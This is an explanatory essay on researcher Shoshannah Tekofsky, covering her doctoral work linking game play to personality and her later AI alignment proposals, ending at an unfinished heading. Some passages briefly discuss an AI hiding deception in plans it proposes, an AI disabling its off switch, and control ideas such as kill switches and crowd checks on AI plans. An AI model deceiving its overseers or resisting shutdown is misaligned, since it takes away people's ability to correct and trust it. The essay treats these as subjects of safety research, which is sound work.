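# Shoshannah Tekofsky on the minds and temperaments of AI alignment researchers

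## Who is Shoshannah Tekofsky, and what did she study before AI alignment?

Shoshannah Tekofsky is a researcher who received her doctorate from Tilburg University in the Netherlands in 2017, with a thesis on what video game play reveals about the player. She moved into AI alignment research in 2022. This field aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Much of the work concerns more powerful future systems, and Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* gives the aim as lowering the risk of catastrophes "such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control". Tekofsky wrote about her move on LessWrong, a public forum on rationality and AI where readers vote on posts. The resulting score, called karma, is a rough sign of how well readers received a post.

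Some of her posts are about the kind of people and thinking that alignment needs. Before she took up that question, she spent years trying to infer personality from behaviour, with mostly negative results.

### Player modelling and the Big Five

Her academic field was player modelling, the inference of facts about a person from their recorded behaviour in a video game. In *You are who you play you are*, Tekofsky (2017) treats it as a field of AI and describes her method as combining theories and questionnaires from psychology with large data sets and exploratory searches from computer science. She did this research under a Dutch graduate school for information and knowledge systems, after completing a master's degree in computer science and working as a game tester. Her doctorate drew on personality psychology but was not a degree in clinical or general psychology.

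The thesis asks how far a player's real-life traits show in play style, and it takes up three of them: personality, age and motivation. For personality Tekofsky relied on the Big Five, the standard model in the field, which describes a person by a score on each of five dimensions:

- Openness is a leaning toward novelty, abstract thinking and creativity.
- Conscientiousness is the tendency to be organised, punctual and meticulous.
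- Extraversion covers sociability and a taste for stimulation.
- Agreeableness is concern for other people's wellbeing and effort to be pleasant to them.
- Neuroticism is the tendency to experience negative emotions. Her questionnaire scored its reverse, emotional stability.

### The PsyOps study

In *PsyOps*, Tekofsky, Spronck and colleagues (2013) investigated whether a player's statistically trackable play style correlates with personality at all. Most personality tests rely on self-reports, whereas a game records thousands of the player's actions while they are thinking about something else. If play style followed personality closely enough, a game could double as a personality test.

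They chose Battlefield 3, a military shooter in which teams fight over objectives and each player picks a type of soldier, a set of weapons and sometimes a vehicle. A public website kept hundreds of statistics on each player's account, which made the game practical to study. For six weeks in the summer of 2012, the team ran a recruitment site with a promotional trailer and offered participants their personality profiles. About 30,000 people visited the front page, and 13,376 completed the form. Each of them rated 100 statements from the International Personality Item Pool, a free and validated Big Five questionnaire, on a five-point scale and allowed the researchers to fetch their game records.

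The team built 173 measures of play style from 826 raw statistics per player, such as kills per death or time spent in each type of vehicle. Only the first 9,366 submissions were usable, because the statistics website changed its format partway through. The team also removed players who gave implausible ages, beginners, and people who had overused a single answer on the questionnaire. By far the largest group removed was people who had not ticked a box asking for a mention in the credits, because the team expected those who wanted their name on the research to answer more seriously. This left 6,373 players.

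Tekofsky and colleagues correlated 173 play measures with five personality dimensions. Of the 865 resulting correlations, 311 were statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, where chance alone would produce about 43. Only four had a correlation coefficient (*r*) above 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. Among the 17,300 pairings of play measures with single questionnaire statements, 4,442 were significant and 17 exceeded 0.1. More conscientious players acted more slowly, and people who endorsed statements about a strong work ethic tended to do worse in the game. The researchers answered yes to their own question, adding that the effects were small, "but significant and numerous".

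In a sample of 6,373 people, even a correlation of about 0.025 is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, though it accounts for less than a tenth of one per cent of the differences between players. Significance is evidence that the relation isn't exactly zero, but it doesn't show that the relation is useful for judging a person.

Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, interprets correlations by sorting people into a low, middle and high third on each of two traits, then counting how often the thirds match. Suppose conscientiousness and speed of play had a correlation of −0.15, which is stronger than nearly any in PsyOps. Of 100 players from the least conscientious third, about 39 would be in the fastest third, 33 in the middle and 27 in the slowest. Guessing "fast" for all 100 would be wrong 61 times, compared with 67 for guessing at random. For players of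 middling conscientiousness, the score is almost useless for predicting speed. At a correlation of 0.05, which is closer to the typical PsyOps result, even the extreme thirds match only about 35 per cent of the time.

Weak correlations can still matter across large groups. Mõttus imagines that a correlation of 0.05 between conscientiousness and health is causal, and that officials raise 100,000 people from low to medium conscientiousness. Nearly 2,000 of them could then move out of the least healthy third. Correlations like these might help a studio adjust a game for millions of players, but they would not help a recruiter who has one applicant's game record.

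### From yes to no

In 2015, Tekofsky, Spronck and colleagues still cited the 2013 paper *PsyOps* in *Past Our Prime* as having confirmed the relationship between play style and personality. In her thesis two years later, Tekofsky analysed the data again under stricter rules and came to the opposite conclusion.

She dropped another 930 players whose records produced infinite values, such as wins per loss for someone who had never lost, which left 5,426. She also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests to limit false positives. With 170 play measures and five personality dimensions, a correlation now needed a *p* value below roughly 0.00006. Fifty-eight of the 850 correlations passed, but none of them exceeded 0.2 and they formed no sensible pattern. None of the 17,000 correlations with single statements passed. In her abstract, she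 writes that personality "displays no clear link to play style".

The stricter threshold can't be the whole explanation. In a sample of 5,426, a correlation of 0.1 passes it easily, so the 17 statement-level correlations above 0.1 from 2013 should still have been significant. Dropping the 930 players, or recalculating some of the measures, presumably explains part of the difference. 58 correlations did pass, so "no clear link" is a judgement about size and coherence as much as a statistical result.

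Tekofsky makes the same point when she compares her work with that of Nick Yee and colleagues, who studied 1,040 players of the online role-playing game World of Warcraft. They found correlations about the same size as hers and called the connection robust. The two teams disagree about how large an effect must be to be meaningful, and more data of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement.

Earlier laboratory studies had found much stronger links, with correlations as high as 0.5, but in samples of only 24, 41 and 44 people, which can produce large correlations by chance. The thesis credits these studies with two things PsyOps lacked, finer personality scores and a record of what players did from moment to moment, including what they chose to say to game characters. A shooter has little dialogue, and a career-wide figure for kills per minute may hide any effect of temperament on individual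 decisions. Tekofsky therefore leaves open whether more detailed data from other genres would show a link. More recently, *Modeling Player Personality Factors from In-Game Behavior and Affective Expression* (2023) again presents games as a possible means of behavioural assessment beyond gaming.

The sample was limited to volunteers keen enough on the game to visit a research site about it, and they played much better than average. Tekofsky guesses that experts converge on whatever works best, which leaves less room for personality to show. If so, the study understates the link between personality and play among ordinary players. The questionnaire was only in English, although about a third of the final sample lived in countries she did not class as English-speaking.

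### Age, and a project with MIT

Age showed up clearly in the same game records. In a first analysis of a single snapshot per player, older players killed less often, scored more slowly and did worse on most measures, with correlations as strong as −0.42. Together, 46 play measures accounted for 45.7 per cent of the variation in age. Because the records contained this much information about age, noisy data can't be the main reason personality didn't show up in them.

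*Past Our Prime* followed 10,416 of the players over two years. For each player, the authors fitted a straight line to each of 59 measures against time played, then related the line's starting level and rate of change to age. Speed and performance fell with age. According to the thesis, everyone improved with practice, and older players gained speed faster than younger ones. The authors suggest that declining cognitive performance, rising conscientiousness and a weaker drive to achieve explain the pattern. That is a plausible reading of other people's research on ageing, but the study did not test its players' cognition.

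Her other large data set came from Project GAMR (Game And Mind Research), which Tekofsky designed and led as a doctoral student with the MIT Media Lab. Tilburg University's *Unique collaboration with MIT on gameplay behavior* (2015) promised "a deep insight into the human mind". Players of World of Warcraft, League of Legends and two later Battlefield games would fill in questionnaires on personality, thinking style and motivation, and the developers Riot Games and DICE would supply records of how they played. Nobody had extracted those records by the time Tekofsky finished her thesis, so she knew which games her roughly 2,760 adult participants played but not how they played them. She was able to build and test a survey of 13 motives for gaming, from competition to escapism, and those motives explained around a tenth of the differences in people's genre preferences.

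### The move into alignment

After reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* in 2022, Tekofsky began to study alignment part-time. The essay argues that humanity is on course to build an AI that kills everyone, and that it is desperately hard to meet even the very low bar of a justified belief that a powerful system "will not kill literally everyone". Tekofsky soon posted "Naive Hypotheses on AI Alignment", a set of beginner's proposals for solving the problem. She had no patience with advice to spend a year or two on the existing literature before offering ideas.

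About three months in, she described all this in an interview with Akash, published on the Effective Altruism Forum. By then she had spent a month in Berkeley, California, meeting as many people in AI safety as she could. She found them hard-working and quick to act. When someone had a good idea, a group would be trying it a week later. She compared the style to Indiana Jones and James Bond. There were also choir evenings, shared dinners and picnics. She told Akash she "instantly felt" that she belonged, which she put down to shared social norms and standards of reasoning.

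Tekofsky then received a research grant, which she announced on 2 December 2022 in *Research Principles for 6 Months of AI Alignment Studies*. She admitted that she did not know whether she was the right person for it. She promised to work publicly for six months and to write up her dead ends along with anything that worked.

Tekofsky recorded those months in *Research Journals*, a series of seven LessWrong posts that received modest karma, from 11 to 53. A review of OpenAI's alignment plans scored highest. A proposal to improve the way humans think together, which became her main research idea, scored 13. She later returned to studying recorded behaviour, this time in machines. In *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, an early 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she discusses how AI agents perform and behave in the AI Village, an open-ended environment for observing them.

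## What did she say makes a good alignment researcher?

In December 2022, Tekofsky said nobody knew what makes a good alignment researcher. A few months later, in a research agenda called *United We Align*, she named three traits worth training in alignment researchers: creativity, emotional resilience and a "security mindset" (the habit of foreseeing how a plan could fail). She had no data for either answer. What she wrote and said on the subject in those months was mostly about working habits, which a person can adopt, and much less about temperament.

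### Showing the work

In *Research Principles for 6 Months of AI Alignment Studies*, the post announcing her grant, Tekofsky argued that the field was too new for anyone to tell what properties a breakthrough researcher would have. She felt driven to work on alignment and knew which of her skills applied, but she couldn't check whether she had those properties until she made progress on the problem. She didn't trust her own opinion on the matter either, because motivated reasoning biases people's judgements of themselves toward what they would like to be true. She concluded that it was better to write down her work as it happened and let it "speak for itself".

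This meant publishing unfinished work, embarrassing confusions and opinions that might be controversial. She accepted that the result would be cluttered, and pointed out that anyone who found her journals too thin could stop reading them. Publishing this way let readers evaluate research while it was in progress. She thought the alternative was an unspoken contest of self-assessment in which social skill counts for too much.

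This is a good argument against self-assessment, but a weaker one for relying on published work. If nobody knows the properties of breakthrough researchers, her readers don't know them either. Alignment was also pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers had not yet agreed on its central problems and methods, so one competent reader could see progress in a post that another thought beside the point. Progress is hard to judge even in more settled work. Neel Nanda, who had supervised more than 20 papers, wrote in *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) that the question of how to know whether you are making progress is "far from settled". He was writing mainly for people who study the inner workings of neural networks, where experiments give quick feedback. Feedback is much slower in the broad theorising that Tekofsky began with.

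Working in the open exposes mistakes and shows how the writer deals with them. When Tekofsky posted *United We Align*, a reader told her that a study she relied on had failed to replicate. "Well spotted," she answered, and said she would look into it the following week. Daniel Kokotajlo listed ways in which humanity as a whole is arguably less capable than a single person, and she added his comment as a footnote. Such exchanges improve the work and give some evidence of the writer's honesty, but little evidence of whether the writer will make a breakthrough, which is what Tekofsky wanted to find out.

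Ordinary competence is easier to judge. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* lists weighted criteria for collaborators on experimental projects, and its author thinks most people can reach a good standard on them with 6 to 18 months of effort. On a first project, carrying out the work well matters more than choosing a direction well, because the senior researcher often chooses the direction. So "nobody knows" is too strong a claim about people who run well-defined experiments, though it is fairer about people trying to find a new direction for the field, as Tekofsky had set out to do.

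### Audience capture

Tekofsky opened her post with one danger of working in public, audience capture, in which an audience's approval gradually reshapes a person's behaviour and values. Her example, which she took from an article, was Nicholas Perry, a vegan whose videos of himself playing the violin drew almost no viewers. In her retelling, he gave up veganism for health reasons and invited people to share his first meal on camera. Viewers came and urged him to eat more, and he did so in video after video until he no longer cared about his health, veganism or the violin.

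Tekofsky compared this to a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi money to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to commit murder. One pill changes him very little, but it weakens his objection to the next. With each video, Perry similarly gave up a small part of his values for a substantial reward. The story is second-hand, and it illustrates how audience capture could work but doesn't show how often it happens.

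She joked that success on LessWrong was unlikely to make her gain 300 pounds, but she seriously asked how new researchers could avoid drifting toward whatever wins approval when the drift is hard to notice. A newcomer on a six-month grant has obvious reasons to care about LessWrong karma.

Her remedy, which came from the same article, was to describe her ideal self in advance and then commit to behaving like that person. Tekofsky committed to three principles for six months: transparency, exploration of new paths (she expected most of them to be dead ends) and "paradigmicity", her word for working toward a coherent picture of the whole problem in which her own work had a place. A written commitment gives a person something fixed to compare herself with, which helps her notice changes too slow to see from day to day. But it doesn't remove the reward, and her promise of transparency put her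 in front of the audience that worried her.

The votes on Tekofsky's journals offer a rough check on whether she let her audience steer her research. Her proposal to improve the way humans think together was one of the least popular on LessWrong and came last of the seven posts on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for alignment research, with 3 karma. Her next post, the review of OpenAI's plans, received 22 karma there and came first on both sites. The votes favored reviewing more plans, but Tekofsky returned to the unpopular idea and built her research agenda around it. This suggests that she chose her own direction, though it is a single case and karma doesn't record all the approval that colleagues and funders give.

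*Research Principles* drew very little response, with 23 karma and three comments on LessWrong and 5 karma and no comments on the Alignment Forum. A reader called mruwnik said a picture in the post was so disturbing that it distracted from the text, and Tekofsky replied that she felt much the same and would remove it. In the third comment, Gunnar Zarncke was intrigued that an alignment researcher would apply the idea to herself and asked, "What is aligning what with what?" He likened reflection to an AI improving itself, except that a person can change only the "software" of the brain. Nobody disputed Tekofsky's argument about researchers or said whether she was the right person for the grant.

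Zarncke's question raises a real difficulty, because committing in advance binds a person to the decision of an earlier self who may have had worse judgement. Someone who changes her mind for good reasons and someone who drifts toward what wins approval can both feel that they have simply learned something. Tekofsky's commitment was fairly safe, because it lasted six months and covered how she would work, not what she would believe. She then replaced this commitment, which had required her to justify each project's place in a plan, with a quite different one. For the research in *United We Align*, she promised playfulness, iteration and collaboration, and she described playfulness as driven entirely by curiosity and less directed at goals than ordinary work.

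### Intuitive leaps and the whole problem

Paradigmicity was the only one of the three December principles that Tekofsky would strongly recommend to every new alignment researcher. Her test was that if somebody asked why she had spent the last month on method X, she should be able to explain promptly, from start to finish, how X might matter to solving alignment. A researcher who can do this has a way to measure progress and is less likely to get lost in a subproblem that is merely enjoyable.

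Her other reason concerned how people find solutions. Sometimes, she wrote, the brain expects a connection between A and B before it has any steps leading from one to the other. This feels like recognising a pattern. The person then looks for a path between the two, and may not find one. Tekofsky suspected that this kind of thinking was key to solving alignment, and that it was more likely in someone who always kept the relations between the major subproblems in mind.

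She had described working this way in her interview with Akash earlier that year. She started by asking what the alignment problem was, then tried to fit what she had read into her own answer, instead of following her curiosity down every path. Early on, this led her to suspect that much of the field was trying to solve alignment for every possible goal, when it only needed to solve it for the goals people would actually give an AI. If so, researchers could search a much smaller space of solutions. The idea is an intuitive leap, and somebody would still have to show that making an AI pursue one chosen goal is any easier than making it pursue an arbitrary one.

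In the same interview, Tekofsky sharply criticized appeals to intuition, which she called "your feelings in a lab coat". Akash had often heard people attribute disagreements between "Paul and Eliezer", two well-known alignment thinkers, to different intuitions about matters such as the relevance of evolution. Tekofsky accepted intuition as a place to start looking, but said it had to become a hypothesis or rest on reasoning to count in a scientific discussion. Otherwise, she said, the two sides had only agreed to disagree.

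These views mostly fit together. Researchers can use an intuitive leap to decide where to look, and her rule governs what they may later offer as an argument. Her account of the leap already includes searching for the missing steps and allows that the search may fail. In *My Research Process*, Nanda gives a reason to insist on this search when he warns that many research insights will be false by default and that researchers must actively try to be sceptical.

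But Tekofsky also told Akash that everybody's intuitions are equal, which is hard to reconcile with the December post. If seeing the whole problem produces better leaps, then the hunches of people who see it deserve more attention than other people's, even before anyone tests them. She could answer that nobody in alignment had yet earned such trust, since the field had so few results to check hunches against. That would have been reasonable in 2022, but it would also leave her without evidence that seeing the whole problem improves anyone's hunches. Her belief that leaps are key to alignment is itself an intuition by her own standard, since she wrote "I suspect" and gave no example of a leap that had worked.

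Starting from the whole problem can also have a drawback. In *Part 2* of a self-described rant about LessWrong's research culture, the author complains that advice to focus on the hard part first discourages people from learning from easier versions of a problem. Tekofsky asked for an overview, and someone with an overview can still work on something small. But a beginner who has to explain how each month's work leads to a solution will struggle to justify practicing on an easy problem.

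### Ideas that sound stupid

Tekofsky told Akash that following up unexplored ideas in a young field often takes a willingness to lose status more than it takes rare intelligence. People tend to assume that an idea is unexplored because exploring it would take an IQ of 200, and she agreed that this was true of some ideas. But she thought others were often neglected because they were so obvious that everybody supposed somebody else was working on them, because the community had decided they weren't smart, or because they looked ridiculous at first. She thought people who say they are able and willing to work on alignment have a duty to explore whatever part of the problem they can, without tying their egos to the fate of their ideas. A stupid idea might give somebody else a smart one, and a community can filter strange ideas more easily than it can produce them.

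Her historical example was imaginary numbers, which are built on the square roots of negative numbers. She recalled from a video series that the first person to work them out found the idea so ridiculous that he never published it, and that his notes were found a century or two after his death. In the usual history, however, Girolamo Cardano published a calculation with such roots in 1545, though he dismissed it as useless, and Rafael Bombelli published rules for working with them in 1572. This version supports her advice better, since Cardano shared an idea he didn't think much of and another mathematician developed it. But it fits less well with her hope that work can be judged on its own merits, because readers in 1545 had little way to judge the idea's worth.

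Filtering also takes time. Tekofsky said that readers can skip a beginner's odd ideas. But the senior researchers best able to spot a good one probably have the least time to look.

*Short Notes on Research Process* describes how she followed much of this advice later in her grant. After a long stretch of reading had left her "somewhat despairing" of finding a useful direction, she began to write and draw whatever seemed interesting, promising or fun on the glass of her office. For each idea, she then worked out the smallest test that would show whether it was worthwhile and doable, and broke that test into steps that would take one to ten working days in total. Each test also had a larger version that would contribute meaningfully to solving alignment if it worked.

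She filled her calendar with meetings and asked everyone for feedback. A mathematician liked one of the algorithmic ideas, and someone interested in governance told her where to find the right people. A senior alignment researcher asked what on earth she was doing, and why she wasn't applying her expertise to something else. She found all of it useful and wasn't sure when to stop. By then she had seven small tests, and while sorting them, she noticed they all concerned collective human intelligence, the problem-solving ability of people working together.

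This is close to the process she had described in December, in which she starts with a hunch and then tests it. But it differs from the top-down method in the interview, because she followed her curiosity first and the theme that tied the projects together came last. The post received 21 karma and no comments.

### Traits, and a trial with GPT-4

*United We Align* contains Tekofsky's most direct statements about the traits of researchers. She argues that alignment is an unusual scientific problem because it has a deadline, and researchers have fewer chances to try a solution and correct it as they get closer to building AI with general human-level abilities. They also have to live with the thought that failure could mean human extinction. Alignment might therefore need people whose traits differ from those of high-performing researchers in other fields.

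She proposed three ways to identify the traits of a good alignment researcher: analyse the writings of successful researchers, interview the best of them about what predicts success, or trace what researchers did before they became good. If the traits proved testable, funders and training programmes could select for them.

She tried the first method on two Alignment Forum posts about language models, one with many upvotes and one with very few. She gave their summaries to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and asked it to describe traits. The first answers were wordy and unhelpful, but they improved when she asked for short descriptions with explicit scores. She then asked which post had been more popular. GPT-4 chose correctly, on the grounds that one had exceptionally novel findings while the other would appeal mainly to specialists. Tekofsky called the results promising, but one correct choice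 between two posts is almost no evidence, since a random guess would be right half the time.

The choice of measure is a more serious problem. In her doctoral research, she compared players' behaviour with their answers to a validated personality questionnaire. Here she compared a text with its upvotes, and the best result she hoped for was a model that predicted an essay's popularity, with factors for selecting or training researchers. Popularity may partly track quality, but it also depends on the topic and the author's writing ability. Tekofsky saw part of this problem, since she thought a model that relied on novelty and writing ability would be the least useful result. She had told Akash that any signal can be gamed, so people end up optimising the signal instead of the thing it stands for. A funder who selected researchers for predicted popularity would have this problem, and would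 reward the drift toward approval that she had tried to guard against in herself.

She wrote that the three traits she named for training "seem obviously helpful", but they don't come from this trial. She thought creativity should help researchers find breakthroughs, and that sessions bringing in ideas from other fields might increase it. Researchers could practise a security mindset by looking for weaknesses in one another's proposals. She suggested workshops developed with therapists to build emotional resilience, which researchers need to cope with the prospect of catastrophe.

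All of this is plausible, and a programme could try it cheaply. Tekofsky expected that, if it worked, researchers would be more productive and stay in the field longer. Long careers would be reasonable evidence that the workshops had made people more resilient. Productivity is harder to interpret, because in 2022 the field had no agreed way to decide which research counted as progress.

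## Why did she want more kinds of thinking in the field?

Tekofsky thought alignment researchers did not yet know how to approach their problem, so she wanted them to try many more ideas. She also wanted them to think better as a group, and she built *United We Align* around that aim. She argued in less detail for recruiting people with different kinds of minds. These proposals are easy to confuse, but evidence for one gives little support to the others. A field can test more ideas without hiring anyone new, and a varied group can still work badly together.

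### Ideas before reading

The advice that had annoyed Tekofsky was for newcomers to read for a year or two, then write about the existing frameworks or how to extend them, and only then turn to their own ideas. She told Akash this was "absolutely backward".

She had already given her reason in 2022, in her first alignment post, which set out her naive hypotheses. When she started reading, she had plenty of ideas for solving alignment, but they fell apart as she learned more, and new ones became harder to find. She called this contamination, meaning that people who read the same material start to think in similar ways, which is bad for a field still looking for its methods. Because she was new, her early ideas were uncontaminated but also not very good. So she decided to write them down while she kept studying. She thought this was worth the trouble even if the chance that one of her bad ideas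 would lead someone experienced to a workable one was below 0.1 per cent.

The post offered four hypotheses. The first was that a few people, given absolute power, would use it to improve everyone's life according to each person's own wishes. Researchers might find the trait responsible, perhaps emotional empathy, and build it into an AI's reward. The second was to confine separate AIs to narrow tasks, so that none could change the world without the others' cooperation. The third was a kill switch that would destroy humans and AI together after any massive failure, modeled on Cold War deterrence. The last was that alignment looks intractable because human wishes are inconsistent, so researchers should first work out what humanity wants.

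Readers were friendly and corrected her quickly. One pointed out that the empathy idea resembled work Steven Byrnes was already doing on "brain-like AGI", which draws on the human brain for ways to align AI. Another doubted that people's values stay the same when they gain power. Tekofsky conceded that her intuition might come from the Stanford prison experiment, which she believed researchers had since refuted. She also conceded that she didn't know how to test the idea. Someone suggested studying winners of large lotteries.

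She had also described corrigibility, an AI's openness to correction, as making an AI smarter than people at solving their problems but "dumber than us at interpreting our goals". A reader thought this too narrow, because a myopic AI, which never gives up reward now for more reward later, would have no motive to disable its off switch, however well it understood people's goals.

The thread is a small but fair test of her method. In one comment section she learned things that might have taken weeks of reading to find. But the empathy hypothesis, which one reader thought the most likely to work, was close to something another researcher was already pursuing. Thinking without having read the literature isn't a reliable way to produce new ideas, because a newcomer may have the same ideas that other newcomers have had and has no way to tell.

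The newcomer who wrote *Miscellaneous First-Pass Alignment Thoughts* also worked this way, having heard from many people that writing down naive hypotheses helps to develop one's thinking and attract feedback. That reason is more modest than Tekofsky's hope of producing new ideas, and the comments she received support it better.

Tekofsky attributed the neglect of some ideas mostly to social causes, but an idea can also look unexplored because somebody tried it, failed and wrote nothing down. She responded by recording her own failures and trying to estimate their value.

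### What a new dead end is worth

In her December 2022 post on research principles, Tekofsky sorted the possible results of her grant by whether they would be useful and whether other people already knew about them. She then guessed her chances of each result under two strategies.

| Result | Aiming for unknown paths | Aiming for known paths |
|---|---|---|
| Known and useful | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Known dead end | 0.2 | 0.1 |
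| New and useful | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| New dead end | 0.6 | 0.09 |

Tekofsky offered these numbers as intuitions, which she thought reflected her own brain more than reality. She worried most that a quarter of her dead ends (0.2 out of 0.8) would be ones her peers could have warned her about. She still preferred to explore, because it gave her ten times the chance of finding a new and useful path. She also argued that the field should value a new dead end as highly as a known useful path, because nobody could be sure that the paths people called useful really were, and because recording a dead end saves others from repeating it.

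She did not work out how valuable a discovery would have to be for exploring to win. The following calculation is not hers, but it uses her probabilities. Let a known useful result be worth 1, a known dead end 0, a new useful path *v* and a new dead end *d*. The expected values are then:

- aiming for unknown paths: 0.1 + 0.1*v* + 0.6*d*
- aiming for known paths: 0.8 + 0.01*v* + 0.09*d*

Exploring is better when *v* is greater than (0.7 − 0.51*d*) / 0.09. If a new dead end is worth 1, as she proposed, a discovery has to be worth only about 2.1 known useful results. That threshold rises to about 4.9 if a new dead end is worth one half, and to about 7.8 if it is worth nothing.

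A new direction for alignment could easily be worth eight ordinary results, so on her numbers exploring can be worthwhile even if dead ends are worthless. But her 10 per cent chance of finding such a direction within six months seems high for a newcomer. Suppose the chance is 5 per cent, and the chance of finding a new dead end rises by five points. For exploring to be worthwhile, a discovery must then be worth 3.5 ordinary results if dead ends count fully, and 17.5 if they count for nothing.

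It is also hard to defend the idea that a dead end is worth as much as a useful result. A dead end helps other people only if they read about it and believe it, and a beginner's failure is weak evidence that an approach can't work, since someone with more skill might succeed. Her journals probably saved somebody some time, but not as much as a useful result would have.

The case is stronger for the field as a whole than for any one researcher. If ten people each have an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a new and useful path, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If all ten follow known paths, with a 1 per cent chance each, that falls to just under 10 per cent. A funder can spread its bets across many researchers. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants in 16 months, at an average of about $37,000.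 One person with a six-month grant gets only one attempt, which will most likely lead to a dead end.

The 65 per cent figure assumes that the explorers' chances of success are independent. Ten explorers with the same education and hunches would tend to reach the same dead ends, so their combined chance would be closer to that of one person. This is probably the best reason to care about who the explorers are as well as how many there are.

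### Humanity as one large mind

Tekofsky's own exploration led her to the idea that groups of people thinking together could help align AI. She wrote about it in her fourth research journal, *Optimizing Human Collective Intelligence to Align AI*, and in 2023 developed it into the six experiments of *United We Align*.

Tekofsky used "intelligence" to mean how good something is at optimisation, or selecting the best option by some criterion. Both people and groups can do this. Psychologists call a person's general ability *g*, and some use *c* for the equivalent in a group. She pictured humanity as a network, with people as the nodes and all communication as the connections. Such a network could get smarter through more people, better people or better coordination.

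She had two reasons for studying it. The first was that a smarter collective might solve alignment before the deadline. The second was that people already cooperate well enough to build rockets and cure diseases, so something must be aligning them with one another. Artificial neural networks began with loose inspiration from the brain, and she wondered whether AI alignment could get a similar start from whatever makes humans help each other. She called this "interhuman alignment" and limited it to the instinctive and emotional desire to help, leaving out calculated trade.

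Tekofsky's evidence for the importance of coordination was a 2010 study led by the psychologist Anita Woolley. It found that a group's performance on a range of tasks correlated at 0.26 with its members' average social sensitivity, meaning their skill at reading other people, compared with 0.19 for the smartest member's intelligence and 0.15 for their average intelligence. Tekofsky concluded that coordination mattered more than the quality of individuals, and thought it was probably the main bottleneck in science too. She added that research groups rarely become more productive beyond about 25 members.

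These figures don't support so strong a conclusion. The *p* values she quotes imply fewer than 200 groups, so the gap between 0.26 and 0.19 could easily be chance. The strongest of the three correlations accounts for only about 7 per cent of the differences between groups. A reader had also pointed out to her that the study failed to replicate, which weakens the argument further. Woolley's *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* reviews ten years of research and still treats collective intelligence as measurable in teams. If members' ability mattered most, Tekofsky would have more reason to look for better researchers and less reason to redesign how they work together.

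Her other main example was Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins. By her account, players solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for years, and their output grew in proportion to their number. When the AI system AlphaFold became better than them at predicting existing structures, the developers built it into the game and the players went on searching for new ones. Tekofsky said Foldit succeeded because every player has the same incentives and because the work divides into pieces that one person can solve and that fit back together.

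A reader had wanted a Foldit for alignment "for ages", but admitted it was a lot to ask. By Tekofsky's own conditions, alignment wasn't ready for one. Foldit can score a folded protein immediately, and nobody has a comparable score for an alignment proposal. Researchers who disagree about what the central problems are will also struggle to break them into pieces.

### The six experiments

One experiment would bring eminent researchers from other fields into alignment. Two more would improve the selection and training of alignment researchers. They include the trial with GPT-4, the only experiment for which *United We Align* reports a result. The other three were about how people think together.

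The researcher Nate Soares had remarked that alignment researchers "don't stack", meaning that adding more of them doesn't produce more progress. Tekofsky responded that she suspected they simply lacked the tools to coordinate, and she wanted to try new platforms quickly and cheaply. In one, groups would draw their mental models of the alignment problem and look for a common set of symbols that could express most of them. On the other, a website, anybody could submit a definition of an alignment term and vote for the best.

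The most technical proposal would coordinate crowds. Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of their outputs, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. It breaks down when an output is too complex for one person to judge. OpenAI planned to give the human judges AI assistants, but then somebody has to make sure that the assistants are aligned. Tekofsky proposed to use more humans instead, in four steps:

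1. An AI produces a plan.
2. Software adds random changes to it, making many different versions.
3. Each person receives one version and improves it step by step, while exchanging information with the others.
4. If everyone arrives at the same plan, people can use it. If they don't, they reject the original, since it may have contained a deception.

The random changes should break up any manipulation that depends on exact wording, and people would carry out only plans they could rebuild for themselves. She saw three ways this could fail. The changes might damage the plan beyond repair, people might rebuild the deception along with the plan, or the process might take too many resources. Agreement is also an imperfect test. People with the same blind spot can agree on a bad plan, and honest people can disagree when a problem has several good solutions. The method would work best with judges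 who make different mistakes.

The last experiment was to model how people align with each other. Tekofsky would read the neuroscience of the bond between parent and child, write an algorithm that reproduces that bond between two simulated agents, and then do the same for other cases, such as how groups converge on a belief. She expected some insight into human alignment, but thought that most likely none of it would directly help align an advanced AI.

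She acknowledged that four of the six experiments in her agenda don't address alignment directly, and she compared the danger to a pyramid scheme, in which everyone recruits people who recruit more people and nobody does the work. She also said she would probably have no positive results after a year. Her case for studying groups rests on her case for exploring. She claimed only that few people had looked in this part of the search, not that it was unusually promising, and she wanted the field to send out dozens of such "probes".

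### Are people aligned with one another?

Several readers of *United We Align* questioned whether humanity is a good model of alignment. One called the idea circular, arguing that an aligned system shouldn't create an unaligned one, so if humanity builds an unaligned AI that destroys it, humanity wasn't aligned either. The defence in the thread was that people do cooperate enough to produce collective intelligence, and that something in them makes this possible. Another reader distinguished intentions from abilities. Almost nobody intends to kill everyone, so if people build a fatal AI, the fault is in their ability to foresee which designs are safe, rather than in their goals. When someone joked that humans aren't good at avoiding the creation of unaligned humans either, the sceptic replied that this is because humans aren't aligned.

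The distinction between intentions and abilities answers the charge of circularity fairly well. Tekofsky's own definition creates a more serious problem. She excluded calculated trade from interhuman alignment, yet much of her evidence for collective intelligence involves incentives. Foldit players earn points, and firms pay their staff. Such cooperation shows that good rules can get useful work out of people who don't especially care about one another. That may be worth knowing for AI, but it isn't evidence that an instinct to help underlies humanity's achievements. The bond between parent and child fits her definition much better, but it usually covers very few people.

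Tekofsky accepted caveats from Daniel Kokotajlo that weaken the other half of the argument. He agreed that humanity far exceeds any individual in breadth of knowledge and in building complicated machines. But he thought humanity was arguably worse than an average person at pursuing a long-term goal coherently, choosing between projects, and reaching the truth on emotionally loaded subjects. Alignment research needs all of these abilities, and a larger network would not obviously provide them.

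Others have since taken up a similar theme. Softmax's *Essays and research* collects writing from 2025 and 2026 on "organic alignment" and collective intelligence, including a piece on teaching AI to "supercooperate". So the direction is less neglected than in 2023, and its neglect was her main reason for choosing it.

### Different kinds of minds

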